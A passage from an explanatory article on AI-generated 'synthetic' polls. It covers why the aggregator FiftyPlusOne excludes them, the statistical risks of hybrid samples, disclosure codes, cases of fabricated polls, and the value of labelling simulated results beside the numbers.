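Some organisations that combine polls have refused to count simulated ones. In *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026), published soon after the Axios interview, the polling site FiftyPlusOne announced that it would exclude any poll with AI-generated respondents. It objects on principle, because a poll consists of asking people, and on statistical grounds. A polling average weights each poll partly by the number of people interviewed, but a company can generate 500 simulated respondents or 50,000 without learning anything more about the public. Simulations may also share errors, because they draw on similar text and past polls. If pollsters in turn relied on simulations, polls and simulations could end up confirming each other.

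These critics are few and not independent. Morris, who led Verasight's Senate test, also uses FiftyPlusOne's database and conducts polls with Verasight. But the statistical argument doesn't depend on who makes it, and extra profiles are nearly worthless in a pretest for the same reason.

FiftyPlusOne also excludes hybrids, such as a March 2026 poll by the Public Sentiment Institute that combined 373 people with 114 AI agents. The agents made up 23% of the sample, so if their support for a proposal were 20 points higher than people's, they would raise the result by 4.7 points. Counting them as people would also shrink the margin of error from about 5.1 points to 4.4, making the poll look more precise even though it was less accurate. Prediction-powered inference avoids both problems, but FiftyPlusOne's rule would apparently exclude it too. The rule is easy to enforce but stricter than necessary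 to avoid these problems.

Novelli and colleagues propose that political parties keep simulated results separate from human ones in their internal reports and never present simulated findings to outsiders as public opinion. Heartland Forward's press release would have broken this rule even though it disclosed the method.

Professional bodies have long had more general standards. The code of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) requires researchers to disclose who paid for a study, how they obtained their sample and what they asked. The market-research association ESOMAR and the International Chamber of Commerce maintain an international code that requires researchers to report their work accurately and transparently. Heartland Forward's summary identifies the sponsor and the company, but not the language model, the wording of the questions or the exact number of simulated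 people, so an outsider could not repeat or judge the study.

The Median Strategies and Wedgewood polls of 2026 differ from Aaru's simulation because those responsible admitted making up the results. Aaru ran the simulation it was paid to run, and others misdescribed the output. Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America*, which covers the Median case, does not report that a model produced Median's data. AAPOR (2026) condemned the fabrication of polling data in October, after another organisation admitted to producing fake polls.

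A label is more useful beside the number, because readers and reporters often copy a percentage without the methodology note. *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), an article by Allen Porter in the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections, describes a hypothetical campaign manager who asks a model what undecided voters thought of last night's debate and gets a convincing answer within minutes. Porter objects that no voter gave that answer. If the health agency publishes its pretest, it could write that "a language model predicted that patients would prefer the pharmacist's text; no patients took part", which is hard to turn into a headline about what patients think.
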